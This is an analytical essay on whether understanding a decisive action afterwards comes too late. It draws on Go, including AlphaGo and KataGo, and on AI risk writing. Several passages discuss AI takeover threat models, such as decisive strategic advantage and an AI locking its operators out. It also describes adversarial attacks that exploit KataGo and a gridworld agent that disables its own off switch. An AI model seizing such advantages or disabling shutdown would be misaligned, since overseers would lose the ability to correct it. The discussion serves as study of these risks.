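# Whether understanding a decisive action after the fact comes too late

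## What the question asks and the terms needed to answer it

Understanding an action after the fact means grasping what it did and why it worked once someone has taken it. How useful this is depends largely on the contest. A Go player who loses tonight can lay the stones out again, look for the move that lost the game and play another game tomorrow. Professionals have studied the games of AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players, in this way. A state whose government has fallen may analyze its defeat just as accurately, but its leaders are no longer in office to use what they learn.

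In both cases the loser is trying to understand a decisive action, meaning one that settles who prevails, whether or not anyone notices at the time. The alternative is review in advance, which means judging a proposed action before it takes effect. This is hardest against a much more capable opponent, because the weaker side should expect to miss the moves that matter. Much of the vocabulary for that situation comes from writers on artificial intelligence, who often explain it with chess.

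### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for the world title. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. To predict either player's next move, he would choose the best move he could find, so his prediction would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is about the final position. He assigns more probability to positions in which Kasparov has won, and less to draws and wins for Mr. G. This belief has content because the results can prove it wrong, even though he cannot derive a single move from it.

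His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each junction he cannot predict whether the car will go left, right or straight, but he is confident enough of reaching the airport to get into the car with a flight to catch. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and every turn were different. He only needs to know that the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough to do it and knows the streets.

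This state of mind is called *Vingean uncertainty* in an entry of that name on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. As an agent gets smarter, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome it will reach. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence and got a rejection letter from his editor that said, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

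Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that a person could, in theory, predict Deep Blue exactly by working through its calculations on paper, but concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. This suggests, though the reader does not say so, that if the weaker player lacks time more than ability, studying the game afterward, when there is time, might close much of the gap.

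An observer can also learn from a surprising move before understanding it. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary machine called RandomBlue. Suppose you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves in every position, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Now suppose each machine plays a move you thought unlikely. RandomBlue's move is probably a blunder, so you should expect to win sooner. Deep Blue, however, plays a move *z* only when it estimates that *z* has a higher value than every other move *y* (EU[*z*] > EU[*y*] for all *y* ≠ *z*). It has probably found something in *z* that you overlooked, so your position is probably worse than you believed.

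That is only a limited warning, since you still don't know what the threat is or how to meet it. You also need good grounds for thinking the opponent is stronger. The effect disappears in a game as small as noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn perfect play.

All of this concerns prediction and leaves open how useful it is to understand the moves afterwards. Suppose the driver in the airport story secretly means to take the passenger somewhere else, and the passenger eventually works out what the turns were for. If he works it out while the car is stopped at a red light with the doors unlocked, he can get out. If he works it out on the motorway, he can perhaps make a phone call. If he works it out a week after arriving, in a locked house, it doesn't help him. His uncertainty at the start of the journey was the same in all three cases.

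### The argument that hindsight comes too late

The pessimistic view of hindsight is easiest to examine as a list of premises about an agent and the side that loses to it.

1. Nobody on the losing side recognises the agent's key move for what it is beforehand.
2. The move takes effect before anyone has reviewed it.
3. Nobody can undo its effect.
4. The losing side has no response left that would rescue its position.
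5. The losing side gets no second attempt.

If all five hold, understanding the move afterwards comes too late to help the loser prevail, in this contest or in another.

If we deny any one of these premises, the conclusion no longer follows. Someone who recognises the move beforehand may be able to prevent it. A reviewer who sees it before it takes effect can refuse it. If a backup can undo the damage, people who understand the move late still know what to restore. A chess player who has lost a queen cannot take the move back but can sometimes win from the worse position, so undoing an effect and responding to it need separate premises. A player with a rematch can use the lesson there. But denying a premise only defeats the argument and doesn't establish that hindsight will help, because a player can get a rematch and lose it in the same way.

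The premise about recognition covers two different situations. In the milder one, nobody thought of the move, but a competent reviewer would see its point if someone explained it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a harder one, strong uncontainability, in which people might not recognise the agent's solution even if told about it in advance. Its example is a person from the 11th century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. Showing the plan to a reviewer helps in the milder situation but may not help in the harder one.

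The same Arbital entry suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might defeat the world's combined military forces if it had a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start, just as a superhuman Go player might beat the human champion after conceding a two-stone handicap. This is an analogy, not evidence. Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see in full, and a war has neither.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, so the argument can't support more confidence in it than we have in the weakest premise. If we give each premise an 80% chance of being true, given the ones above it, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chances for the later premises should probably be higher against an opponent who chooses moves carefully, because such an opponent will prefer moves that are hard to spot and hard to reverse. The argument is therefore stronger for a deliberate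 attack than for an accident of the same size.

Each premise depends on different facts, so each needs its own test. How well experts can understand a winning move after the game is relevant to recognition, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a fallen government can return.

### Bostrom's case against trial and error

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an early defence of the premise that there will be no second attempt. He defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He argues that humanity cannot meet such risks by trial and error, and calls the reactive approach of "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience" unworkable. In his view, people have to foresee new kinds of threat and pay for prevention before they have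 seen the harm.

Part of this is true by definition, because a disaster that humanity recovered from and learned from would not be existential in Bostrom's sense. Evidence has to settle whether a particular danger is existential, and people disagree about that. Steve Fuller, in an essay for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), argues that humans are not powerful enough to build a weapon that would annihilate everyone, and that they could recover from errors made in the normal advance of science. His view implies that few, if any, technological dangers are existential. But it depends heavily on the word "normal", since Bostrom worries about technologies that depart from the normal advance of science.

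Bostrom keeps the class narrow. He counts a world war fought with conventional weapons or a decade-long Nazi-style Reich as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though he notes that either could be terminal for particular groups. Since an event can deny its direct victims a second attempt while everyone else can learn from it, a claim that there is no second attempt has to specify whom it covers.

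He also concedes that experience sometimes helps. Researchers can use the impacts of smaller meteors to help estimate the probability of one large enough to destroy our species. But he says that most of the serious risks have no such precedent. He gives the example of the first atomic bomb. Before it was detonated, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but if it had happened, no one would have survived to learn from it.

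In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler contrasts controlling a superintelligence with ordinary engineering. A space agency that fails to land a craft can try again after spending a few more years and some hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the book, a failure to control a superintelligence could kill everyone, which would make the first critical try (the first occasion on which people could not recover from a failure of AI alignment) the last one too.

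### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the standard term, "decisive strategic advantage", for a position in which several of the premises would hold at once. An agent or group of agents has this advantage when its technological and other advantages are enough to achieve "complete world domination" if it tried. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, reconstructs the argument around this term: machine intelligence is easy to improve, so a machine that improves itself goes through an intelligence explosion (a rapidly accelerating rise in intelligence), gains a decisive strategic advantage and then determines what happens to humanity. The critique also faults Bostrom for never defining intelligence in a quantifiable way, which makes the early steps hard to check.

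The words "if it tried" make the advantage a position that an actor can hold without using. The decisive action may therefore be the event that wins this position, perhaps years before anyone visibly uses it.

An agent in that position could block repairs, defeat resistance and refuse a rematch. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the position more strictly, as having "effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents". Under that definition the losing side cannot respond, so the dispute becomes whether any agent could reach such a position. The requirements also change over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that would have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction because the winner may also have to be safe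 from future attacks.

History gives no clear example of a decisive advantage. In Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group thread *Superintelligence 7*, one commenter proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others replied that the Spaniards had help from disease and large numbers of local rebels. Commenters also considered the first years of the atomic bomb, when only the United States had it. A sceptic answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would not have collapsed over the loss of a few cities. These are forum comments, and nobody can test what would have happened in the 1940s, but they show how hard it is to judge whether an advantage was decisive even when the history is well documented.

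The doubts are more specific for AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that development may be continuous enough that no single step in capability confers a decisive advantage. A leader might need a lead large and sudden enough to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Rivals might also steal the leader's model and catch up, since the major AI companies are unlikely to be secure soon against the best-resourced states. The risk of theft is a good reason to doubt that one company or country would stay ahead of another. It is much less reassuring about an AI that its own developers cannot control, because a thief could not control it either.

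The argument about hindsight also applies to catastrophes short of world domination. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposes a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. His example is an AI that acts too early and kills hundreds of millions of people. Such an AI might lose in the end, and the survivors could study what happened and prepare for the next one, but their understanding would come too late for the people it killed.

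### What people want hindsight for

Whether understanding comes "too late" depends on what someone wants to do with it. To restore the present position, they must understand the action within the window for repair, which is the time from the action until no available response can restore the position. To do better next time, they need a similar enough situation to arise for the lesson to apply. To assign responsibility, they need only evidence and someone who still has the standing to judge. After France fell in 1940, people began searching for culprits long before anyone could restore the Republic.

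These uses are easy to confuse. "We would work out what happened eventually" is often true, and it is a fair answer to someone who worries that the guilty will go unnamed. But it doesn't help someone who worries about losing unless the damage can be repaired or there is a rematch.

Responsibility can affect who prevails through deterrence, since an agent that expects investigators to identify it later may decide not to act. But deterrence works only if somebody will still be able to punish the agent when the investigation ends, and an agent with a decisive strategic advantage could make sure that nobody can.

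## Whether a superior player's move can be understood after the game

People who fail to recognise a winning move beforehand may still understand it afterwards, and Go is a good game for finding out how often they do. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other, and anyone can write down every move. In March 2016 AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the leading player of the previous decade, as Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records. Professionals have since had ten years and stronger programs to help them study those games, so we can compare what they believed at the time with what they found later.

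### What people saw in March 2016

The best-known move of the match is AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it down, played on the fifth line, farther from the edge than usual for that move. According to a viewer in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*, the commentator Michael Redmond, a top-ranked (9-dan) American professional, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. Wei's *Chasm of comprehension* quotes press reports that another commentator thought the move was a mistake and that Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Fan Hui, a European champion who had practised against AlphaGo for months, also reacted with disbelief but came to find the move beautiful. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in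 10,000.

The commentators also had trouble seeing who was winning. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, said after the game that the program had been confident of victory from the midway point, while the professionals could not tell which player was ahead. The article gives the game's length as nearly five hours, so DeepMind's engineers may have known the likely result a couple of hours before the audience did. Lee said at the press conference that he had never felt he was leading. He may have read the board better than the commentators, but he was speaking after he had lost, and people's memories of what they expected are unreliable once they know the result.

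AlphaGo's way of choosing moves made its lead hard to see. It chose the move with the highest probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a move with a 90% chance of winning by half a point over one with an 80% chance of winning by twenty points. People judge a game largely by counting territory, so a position that AlphaGo had almost won could look level to them.

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, written after the second game and published during the third, Yudkowsky (2016) suspected that there was no turning point to find. Lee's chances may have fallen a little with each slightly imperfect move, and some professionals may have misread the board when they thought that the early games had favoured him and then shifted. More generally, Yudkowsky warned that someone facing a smarter opponent may not realise that he is beaten, or even in trouble, until the contest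 is over. He did not accuse AlphaGo of hiding its strength, because it had trained by playing itself and probably had no model of human opponents. He took the misleading appearance to be an accident of how Go works and how people play it.

Lee then won the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note saying the result at least partly invalidated what he had written. AlphaGo now looked to him like a superhuman player with bugs, whose odd moves were mostly too clever for people to follow but occasionally bad. He used the name Kasparov Window for the range of strength in which a program is partly superhuman but a person can still learn its flaws and sometimes beat it, and he allowed that this range might be wider than he had thought. He also conceded that the games might have looked even because of a quirk in AlphaGo's search method, and predicted that stronger programs would settle the matter in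 a few years.

### What stronger programs found later

Most players now use KataGo for this kind of analysis. It is free to download and stronger than AlphaGo was, and in its analysis move 37 looks good but fairly ordinary. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a review on a site for analysing games, found that KataGo would have made one exchange of moves before playing the same move. In the discussion of move 37, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, says that a recent version of its neural network gives the move a probability of about 25% before searching any variations. The evaluation of the position hardly changes over that move and the two or three after it. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options about as good.

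Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, while Wu's 25% describes how inclined a strong program is to play it. Together, the figures show how far human habits in 2016 were from good play in that position, but neither measures how much the move was worth.

Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still calls move 37 decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. But a stone can be useful without settling the game. If AlphaGo could have played elsewhere and been about as well placed, move 37 didn't change the likely result. Wu's evidence is better on this point because it compares the move with its alternatives, and anyone with a computer can repeat the comparison. Move 37 was startling, and AlphaGo won the game, but the move was probably not decisive in the sense used here.

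Lee's own famous move has the opposite history. In the fourth game, AlphaGo held a strong position until Lee played move 78, which Google also gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo answered with a mistake and later resigned. Redmond called the move brilliant that day, but by the next day he had gone through the game carefully and concluded that it didn't work, according to Garlock's *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016). DeepMind's engineers were still trying to find out why AlphaGo had gone wrong. A later review, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), supports Redmond's conclusion, since KataGo would have stayed comfortably ahead in AlphaGo's position.

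Move 78 decided a game although it was unsound. The explanation for its success must be a fault in AlphaGo, because the position on the board does not explain it. One professional needed only a day, and no stronger program, to see that the move should have failed.

The stronger programs have confirmed Yudkowsky's forecast of a slow, unnoticed loss, at least as a description of how people usually lose to them. By 2017 a later version of AlphaGo had won 60 online games against professionals without a defeat, and Wu says that modern programs evaluate many of those games as very bad for the human by the end of the opening. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives*, says that a program gains a few points from its opponent's visible errors and most of the rest of its lead from losses of a fraction of a point, each too small for anyone to call a mistake.

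However, AlphaGo's particular goal had a lot to do with why the game looked close. KataGo uses estimates of both the score and the chance of winning to choose its moves, so Morse says that it doesn't give points away when it is ahead, as AlphaGo did. Some broadcasters show KataGo's estimate on screen, so viewers can now know that the world's best player is losing before he does. During the 2016 games, only DeepMind's staff could see AlphaGo's assessments. DeepMind published them six months later in commentaries on all five games, prepared with Fan Hui and two other professionals, according to American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* (2016).

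### Recognising a plan, seeing it work and understanding it

Everyone who watched move 37 could at least see what kind of thing it was, but the 11th-century reader of the air-conditioner blueprint, who illustrates strong uncontainability, could not. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* attributes this to facts he lacks. He could follow a suggestion to cool his house with river water, but he doesn't know how the pressure of a gas is related to its temperature. More time or the ability to consider millions of designs would not help, because he would reject the right one when he came across it.

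Arbital's example assumes that nobody runs the machine for him or explains how it works. If someone did install it and switch it on, he would know that it cools the house, because he could feel it. He could tell a working one from a broken one, and might guess that blocking the vents would stop it. He still couldn't repair the compressor or say whether a different design would work. For that he would need the physics, which a patient teacher could perhaps explain in a year or two. Strong uncontainability is a claim about what people can recognise in advance, and it leaves open how much they can work out once the thing is running.

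Knowing that a plan worked may be enough for some purposes. A defender who has seen intruders come through a door can brick it up without knowing how they picked the lock. But if the intruders have a general method for opening locks, bricking up one door will do little good, and only someone who understands the method can predict which door they will open next.

Yudkowsky argues that professionals sometimes failed to see AlphaGo's moves as strong even after seeing the result. A finished game shows only one of the many ways it could have gone. If a move was good because it threatened something, and the opponent avoided the threat, the record doesn't show the move's purpose. In 2017 DeepMind released 55 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Months later, according to the reports quoted by Wei, some of the early moves still baffled the best players in the world. Redmond said that people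 tended to give up on the openings.

These moves are weak evidence that anything in Go is permanently beyond people, because months are a short time and professional openings have changed a good deal since. Yudkowsky treats Go as a small-scale illustration, since people know its rules completely. He expects the problem to be much worse in a domain that people understand poorly, such as the human brain. This seems reasonable, but a game can't test it.

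Wu's account of move 37 suggests another way understanding can fall short. He says that the variations following the move are not complicated. Professionals lacked a sense of whether the resulting shapes would be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, and he doubts that anyone could put that sense into words that did more than end the conversation. Players can acquire it by practising with strong programs and use it in their next game, but they would struggle to pass it on to a committee that had to approve or reject a move based on written reasons.

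### What players have learned from stronger programs

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint later published in PNAS, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether experts can learn from a superhuman program. They searched the neural network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess, for patterns behind its moves. They kept those that another network could learn from examples and that human games did not already contain. Four top grandmasters then solved chess positions based on these patterns unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

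This is encouraging because the last stage used positions that the players had not seen, so they could not succeed by remembering the answers. But there were only four players, and people often get better at an unfamiliar kind of puzzle just through practice. The researchers had also excluded the patterns that seemed hardest to teach. Their result shows that experts can learn some of what a superhuman program has discovered, but it gives little evidence about whether they can learn the rest.

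Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied professional Go players in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (PNAS, 2023). They compared more than 5.8 million moves the players made between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have played. The players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Moves that nobody had played before in the same situation became more common, and their quality improved.

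A Go program scores the play in this study, and the players had been training with Go programs, so someone who copies the opening a program rates highest will score higher even without understanding it. An amateur in the discussion of move 37 admits roughly this, saying that some old sequences have vanished from games at his level because stronger sources say they are bad, though players like him can't follow all the reasons. Wu guesses that new strategies help people less than fast, consistent feedback on their own mistakes. If he is right, most of the improvement comes from ordinary practice with a better teacher, and little from working out what surprising moves mean.

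The most recent test was in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo. He began each with a two-stone handicap, an advantage of about 18 points. He had asked for the handicap because, he said, "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game."

KataGo's second move in the first game was an approach to Shin's corner from an unusual distance. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin afterwards thought the move was probably a mistake worth about one point, and that it had made a month of preparation useless. He played too defensively, then felt obliged to attack, and lost. He seems to have understood the move quite well, perhaps even during the game. This did not help him, because the damage came from being in a position he had not prepared for.

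Shin won the second game partly because of what he had learned from programs. KataGo entered one of the long opening sequences that players have adopted since AlphaGo, and Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. By the end, a quarter of the board was settled and his lead was much safer. He won the third game by 11.5 points, and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%. The commentator Park Jung-sang thought that, without ten years of training with AI, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult for a human.

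Park's claim is an opinion that nobody can check. Morse also points out that the organisers had toned down some of KataGo's settings for handicap games, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating it regularly on these terms. But the result fits the other evidence. A decade of studying finished games has let the best human hold on to an 18-point start, at least sometimes, but has not brought him close to winning on equal terms.

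### A weakness that people learned to use

People have also learned to beat programs by studying their faults. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes how researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to defeat KataGo. Go programs normally improve by playing copies of themselves, but the adversary played a fixed version of KataGo and could query it for its move in any position. Once the adversary won consistently, the researchers replaced its opponent with a stronger version.

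The adversary first found a trick with the scoring rules, which the researchers blocked by hand. It then found a real weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo's network rated the ring as almost impossible to capture until it was too late to save the stones. The adversary was trained with 14% as much computing power as KataGo. It won every game against a version that was as strong as a top European professional and played without searching ahead. It won 96% of games against a superhuman version that simulated 4,096 moves for each move it played, and 72% against one that simulated 10 million.

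Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an amateur player, studied the adversary's games until he could carry out the attack himself. He then repeatedly beat superhuman versions of KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, without help from a computer. Other players have used the method against more programs. Pelrine clearly understood something about why the adversary won, since he could apply the method in games the adversary had never played.

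This case does not show that people can usually find the flaw in a stronger opponent by thinking hard about its games. KataGo had been public for years without its users finding this weakness. A machine found it by playing an enormous number of games against a fixed version of KataGo that it could query freely, and a human then recognised the pattern, which happened to be simple. The weakness became famous because it was easy to grasp. Morse believes that many others exist and that most would be much harder for a person to understand.

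Understanding the weakness did not make it easy to repair, either. By July 2023 the researchers and Wu had both tried to fix it and failed. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including training on examples of the attack and changing the design of the network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three, mostly with new versions of the same ring. Morse said in August 2026 that further training had made KataGo good at the positions people used to exploit, and that the obvious form of the attack no longer works. The two accounts are compatible, because developers can remove the examples they have while the general weakness survives in a form that nobody has found yet.

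### Telling real understanding from a good story

Most explanations of brilliant moves are never put to a test like Pelrine's. They are given after the game, when everyone knows who won, which is a bad time to judge them. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed why in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people an account of a historical conflict, such as a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with several possible outcomes. He told some of them that a particular outcome had happened and asked how likely each outcome had looked from the facts given. People rated an outcome as more likely when they believed it had happened, and this belief also changed which facts they thought were important. They were largely unaware of the effect, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not known the result.

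The reactions to move 37 look like a case of this. The viewer who described Redmond moving the stone recalls that commentators first thought it was misplaced, then said they didn't understand the move, then said it was known to be bad, and then became grudgingly interested. After AlphaGo won, people called the move a stroke of genius. Hassabis remarked that the stone was in exactly the right place a hundred moves later, but that is true of many stones in many won games. A fight that spreads across the board will reach some of the stones already there, and those will seem to have been placed with foresight.

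Some explanations fit every winning move, so they don't explain why any particular move worked. A commentator could say "It built influence in the centre while keeping its options open" about many moves in a professional game. Yudkowsky deliberately offers the purest example when he says that we should think of a superhuman player's move as the one that leads to a later win, as if a time machine had selected it. This is sound advice for predicting the result, but it applies equally to any other move the program might have played, so a reader learns nothing about Go from it.

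Respect for a strong opponent can mislead people in the same way. Kasparov resigned a drawn game in 1997 because he assumed that Deep Blue must have ruled out the draw. Morse sees a milder version of this mistake in weaker players who become far too sure that a move is right because KataGo agrees with it.

A better check is whether the explanation predicts good moves in new positions. Morse already studies this way. He forms a theory about a position, such as that a certain move should gain him half a point, and then checks it with KataGo. If KataGo rates the move as a three-point loss, he has learned that the theory was wrong and can try to improve it. A reviewer could apply the check to a famous move as follows.

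1. Write the explanation down as a rule that says when this kind of move is good and when it is bad.
2. Collect positions that played no part in forming the rule, including some that look similar but where the move should fail.
3. Have players who know the rule commit to an answer for each position before anyone consults a program.
4. Compare their answers with the program's, and with those of equally strong players who have not seen the rule.

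The test needs positions where the move is wrong, because otherwise a player who always recommends it would get full marks. Suppose there are 40 positions and the move is right in 20 of them. Someone tossing a coin would get 30 or more answers right only about once in 900 attempts, so a score of 30 would be good evidence of some knowledge. The comparison with other strong players then shows whether that knowledge came from the explanation. The grandmasters in Schut's study passed roughly this kind of test, without the comparison group, and Pelrine passed a harder one. Nobody seems to have tried such a test on the popular explanations of move 37. The person who began the online discussion of that move offered up to $100 for an explanation that would let them pass almost exactly this kind of test.

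The check has two weaknesses. Players can pass it by intuition alone, as Wu would expect for moves like move 37, though that is fine for someone who only needs to play well. The check also relies on the program being right. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a progress report on KataGo from a trading firm, describes a classical Go problem that earlier programs almost completely failed to analyze correctly, and lists unusual shapes and long-distance fights as known blind spots. Shin Jin-seo sometimes rejects KataGo's recommendation when he comments on his own games. In positions like these, a player could fail the check because their judgment is better than the program's.

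### Why this works for games

Several features of Go make this analysis easier. The list of moves is a complete record of what happened on the board. The rules are known, so an analyst can restore any position and try a different move as often as necessary. Both players agree on who won. Analysts can check their answers with programs that are stronger than either player of 2016 and have no stake in the result. Players can also use what they learn in later games.

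Even in Go, people sometimes disagree about who won. The adversary's first trick was to secure one corner, scatter a few stones in KataGo's territory and then pass. KataGo passed too, which ended the game, and it got no points under the computer scoring rules for the area around those stray stones. Human players would have counted the same board as an easy win for KataGo, and some of them objected that the researchers had not really beaten it. If people can disagree about who won a game of Go, they will certainly disagree about who won a trade dispute or an influence campaign, and they can't look for the decisive action until they know the outcome.

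Outside games, the record is usually the first thing lost. Kasparov complained in 1997 that IBM resisted showing him the printouts of Deep Blue's calculations, and an opponent with more at stake than a chess computer can act in secret or destroy the evidence. But some real events leave a good record. Wei mentions the investigation of a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove under a truck. Investigators established that the driver had about seven seconds to see the truck and brake, and they cleared Autopilot of blame. Wei expects such questions of responsibility to get harder as the software becomes more complex, and says he can't work out why his own car keeps drifting into the right-hand lane on one ramp.

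A deeper problem is that nobody has a complete list of the moves available in a war or on a computer network. Arbital points out that even a game takes place inside the real world, and gives the hypothetical example of a noughts-and-crosses program that gets a message out to the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. An analyst who studied only the board would see perfect play by both sides and be unable to explain the result. Without known rules, it is also hard to say what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Shin and colleagues had a program generate 58 billion alternative lines of play to judge professionals' moves, but a historian has only the events that happened and has to imagine the alternatives.

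Stronger tools made the largest difference to what we now know about the 2016 match, but they may be the hardest condition to meet against a highly capable AI. Analysts could use KataGo to correct the stories about AlphaGo because it was better at Go and independent of the people telling them. When the most capable system in the world wins, every available analyst is weaker than it except a copy of it, whose explanation may not be honest. Weaker analysts can still achieve something, as the adversary did against KataGo, but the adversary needed an opponent that stayed the same, answered millions of queries and had nothing to gain by misleading it. Developers who still control a copy of the system could recreate those conditions in a laboratory, but people who have lost control of it probably could not.

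## Whether the effects of an action can be undone

Go players study a lost game without expecting to change its result, but in other parts of life people can sometimes change the outcome. An accountant who finds out on Friday why Tuesday's payroll went wrong can still pay the missing wages. Late understanding is worth more when the damage is reversible, though "reversible" is a very incomplete description of the damage.

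Whether damage is irreversible depends on who has to repair it, by when, at what cost and how closely the result must match the original. Suppose a fire destroys a town library. An insured town can rebuild it in three years, but a bankrupt one can't pay for the work. A student who needs one of the books for an exam on Friday can't wait that long. New copies can replace the novels, but nobody can replace the only handwritten register of the parish's births.

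### Measuring what an action puts out of reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to measure reversibility. They wanted a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect rewards, to do its task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. A ban on all irreversible acts would also stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette, so they subtract a penalty from the agent's reward instead. The penalty should outweigh the small gain from taking a shortcut through the vase but not the large gain from making the omelette.

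The obvious penalty depends on whether the agent can still get back to a chosen baseline state, such as the one it started in. But this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. An agent that has broken one vase has no further reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Relative reachability avoids this by counting how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

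d(*s*; *s′*) = (1/*N*) × Σₓ max(R(*s′*; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is the baseline state and *N* is the number of possible states. R(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to another state *x*, from 0 (never) to 1. The formula averages, over all *N* states, how much less reachable each *x* is from *s* than from *s′*, counting any gain as zero.

A room with three vases, each either intact or broken, has 2³ = 8 possible states if we ignore where the agent is standing. R is 1 if the agent can reach a state at all and 0 if it can't. When all three vases are intact, the agent can reach every state, because it can break any vase. Once it has broken one, it can never reach the four states in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 4/8.

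| Vases broken | States still reachable | Obvious penalty | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

The new penalty grows with the damage, but each broken vase adds only half as much as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first ten brings the penalty to 0.999, and breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001. This is partly because the formula gives every state the same weight, although people care far more about some states than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights, which an agent might learn from human feedback.

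The formula handles some of the questions about the library better than others. It can account for time, because R can shrink with each step needed to reach a state. At the rate used in the experiments, 0.99 per step, a state 10 steps away counts as 0.90 and one 100 steps away as 0.37. As the paper acknowledges, the formula leaves out other costs, so a state one very expensive step away counts as close. The required level of detail depends on how the designer describes the states. A new vase from a shop restores a state that records only how many vases are on the shelf, but not one that records which vase came from someone's grandmother.

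For a contest, the worst gap in R is that it assumes the agent itself does the restoring, using the best plan available to it. An AI that had locked its operators out of a building, but could let them back in at any time, would have put almost nothing out of its own reach, even if the operators had no way to get back in themselves. To find out whether a losing side can recover, we would have to calculate R from what that side can do.

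The choice of baseline, the state with which the present is compared, also matters. Krakovna and colleagues tested several in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it could not be reversed. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt sometimes collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Their preferred baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action, with a forecast added to catch delayed effects. Relative reachability with this baseline avoided both mistakes. It also led the agent to push a box where it could still be moved, rather than into a corner.

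In another of their experiments, which bears more directly on losing control, the agent could disable its off switch. When the baseline was a world in which the agent never acted, the formula above led the agent to disable the switch. A likely reason is that an agent nobody can switch off can reach more states, and the formula ignores gains. Under some versions that penalised gains as well as losses, the agent left the switch alone. But penalising gains also discourages the agent from making useful changes.

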